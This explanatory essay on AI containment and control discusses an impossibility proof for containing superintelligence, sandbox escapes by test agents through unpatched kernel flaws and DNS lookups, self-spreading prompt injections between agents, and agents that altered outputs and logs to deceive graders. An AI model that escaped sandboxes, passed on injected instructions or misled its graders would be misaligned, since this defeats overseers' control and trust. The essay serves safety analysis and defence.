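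In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how researchers could build a container for safely testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI) without knowing its motives or abilities. An AGI is an AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and the paper warns that it might tamper with the test or copy itself onto the internet. Ten years later, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did get out during tests, although they were mostly trying to complete a benchmark.

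AI control is the study of safeguards, including monitoring and restrictions, meant to keep an AI system safe even if the model is trying to defeat them. It covers much of containment, with the added assumption that the model is hostile. That assumption is now plausible, since OpenAI found that some of its July agents had tried to alter their outputs and message logs to deceive the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors read.

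### A proof that perfect containment is impossible

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can contain a superintelligence even in principle. They published a journal version in 2021. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can decide this correctly for every program and every input. The argument then goes as follows:

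1. Suppose that somebody has a perfect checker called Harm. For any program and input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Running T in isolation from the world harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T finishes, so

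   Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = yes ⟺ T finishes on input I

5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. That is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no procedure can decide in every case whether to let it act.

The step from the checker to real containment depends on an unusually strict definition. The paper calls a system containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise, so the strategy may never refuse a harmless action. Security engineers routinely accept such refusals. A rule that blocks every program is useless, but it is safe and requires no prediction.

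Some useful rules fall between these extremes. No general method can tell whether T will ever finish, but running it for a million steps shows whether it finishes within that limit. A cautious controller could approve only programs that it can show to be harmless for a fixed number of steps, stop them at that point, and refuse everything else. Such a controller would refuse some harmless programs, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

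The proof also assumes that the program has at least one harmful operation available. Containment tries to remove such operations. If the parser agent has no credential for merging, the code host can refuse a merge without predicting the agent's behaviour.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They doubt this helps with a superintelligence, which would need rich information about the world to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change. That may be right, but it is a claim about how much less useful restrictions would make the system, and the mathematics doesn't establish it.

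Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' use of Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to a wide range of questions about what programs do. Fox finds that the theorem does not in general prove that it is impossible to decide whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. Even if the original argument holds, it gives no reason to prefer alignment to containment, because a perfect test of whether any given model is aligned would also have to predict harm and would face the same obstacle.

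### Would better sandboxes have been enough?

Since July, people have disagreed about how much to expect from containment. The chief executive of the software company Coder wrote in TechRadar that the idea of AI breaking out is a red herring and that the Hugging Face incident would have gone "very differently with a properly configured sandbox". Anthropic similarly believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that researchers need to strengthen sandboxes, and stressed how hard models are to understand. If he is right about the models, that is a good reason to rely on boundaries that engineers can inspect.

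Some details of the OpenAI case support this view. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it left unpatched a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. In September, another of its agents reached a remote chatbot through domain name lookups, a well-known way of getting data past a network filter. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

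But OpenAI says that it had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. If a sandbox is called badly configured whenever an agent escapes from it, no escape could be evidence against the view. A fair test would specify a good configuration in advance and then let capable agents attack it. The experiment that Schneier cites comes close to this. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a capable hacking agent, although Trail of Bits also reported that the agent did not escape from Firecracker.

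A different objection is that harm can spread between sandboxes through channels such as email, even when every sandbox works. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes injected instructions that OpenAI's automated attacker found in simulated environments. Agents that read these instructions copied them into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them, much as a computer worm spreads. In such an attack, every agent stays inside its sandbox and uses only the email access it needs.

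Whether such a worm grows depends on how many new agents each affected agent passes it to:

spread = messages sent to other agents × share of recipients that obey and pass it on

In a hypothetical example, an agent sends 40 such messages and 5% succeed, so it affects 40 × 0.05 = 2 others. The number of newly affected agents doubles each round and reaches 32 after five rounds. If training reduces the share that obey to 1%, each agent affects an average of only 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 others, and the outbreak dies out. Limiting each agent to ten messages has almost the same effect, because 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. OpenAI plans to train future models against copying such instructions, while outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write and send.

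OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulation, and Green says nobody has yet seen such an attack in real use. The July message board is stronger evidence, because real agents picked up goals from strangers through a package service they were allowed to use. This objection is convincing against only isolating agents individually. It is weaker against containment as a whole, which also includes rate limits and rules on where data from untrusted sources may go.

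On a third view, containment helps for a while, but the safety of the most capable systems will have to depend on alignment. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that capability control is at best a temporary aid, unless people intend to keep a superintelligence locked up forever. Anthropic similarly says that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers, and that Claude should ultimately behave well when the other layers fail. More capable models find more flaws, and people give them wider access because they are more useful, so a boundary has to withstand more.

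This view may be right about the distant future, but it requires alignment to be very reliable. Anthropic calls robustly aligning extremely powerful models an unsolved problem, and its pre-release tests did not predict what Mythos 5 would do. A company that relaxed its boundaries today because it trusted its model would be relying on alignment, which is harder to check than containment.

The incidents allow a rough comparison, by asking whether changing one layer and leaving the other alone would have prevented the harm.

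| Case | A tighter environment alone | A better-behaved model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Phished employee | Yes, by hiding the file or blocking the connection | Doubtful, because the request looked routine |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes, by closing the internet connection | Probably, since clear warnings stopped two of the models in most replays |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably, but only by closing indirect routes through unknown flaws | Probably, since some agents refused to take part |
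| UK institute's test | Only by restricting access that the test was meant to allow | Yes |
| Self-copying instructions | Partly, by limiting what agents can send | Partly, by lowering the share that obey |

For current agents, the table supports relying on containment when a task needs little access and on alignment when it needs a lot. It can't settle the argument about far more capable systems. The most useful evidence there would come from having successive models repeatedly attack the same boundary, changed only by security updates. If the best boundaries keep holding as models improve, the case for relying on sandboxes is stronger. If each new generation gets out with less effort, containment is only a temporary protection. Evidence on alignment will be harder to collect, because a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised it as a test.

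### Can a strong boundary weaken the incentive to align?

Containment can reduce the financial value of alignment training to a company. Suppose better training would halve an agent's yearly chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. If a failure costs $100,000, the training saves an average of 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 a year. If a sandbox has already limited the damage to $10,000, the same training saves only $100, so a company that counted only its own losses would spend less on alignment. In practice, however, companies tend to give agents more access when containment improves, which raises the possible damage and therefore the value of training.

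Direct evidence is limited. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran its hacking tests without the safety classifiers it uses in products. Anthropic says this is safe only if the test is properly contained. So confidence in containment led both companies to omit another safeguard, although classifiers are not the same as alignment training.

Anthropic once cut back its alignment training to make a model more usable, with no sign that trust in sandboxes played a part. While developing Mythos 5, it trained one version of the model with some early exercises in which a genuine obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained another version without them. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there were weak signs that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version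 and now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

Containment can also damage alignment more directly. When a sandbox blocks something that a training task requires, the model can succeed only by getting around the block, and training rewards it if it does. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings especially often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. Developers should keep the sandbox just as strict, but they can check that each task is possible within its limits and reward a model for stopping when it isn't. OpenAI is now adding graders that do this, and Anthropic is expanding the kind of exercise it left out of Mythos 5.
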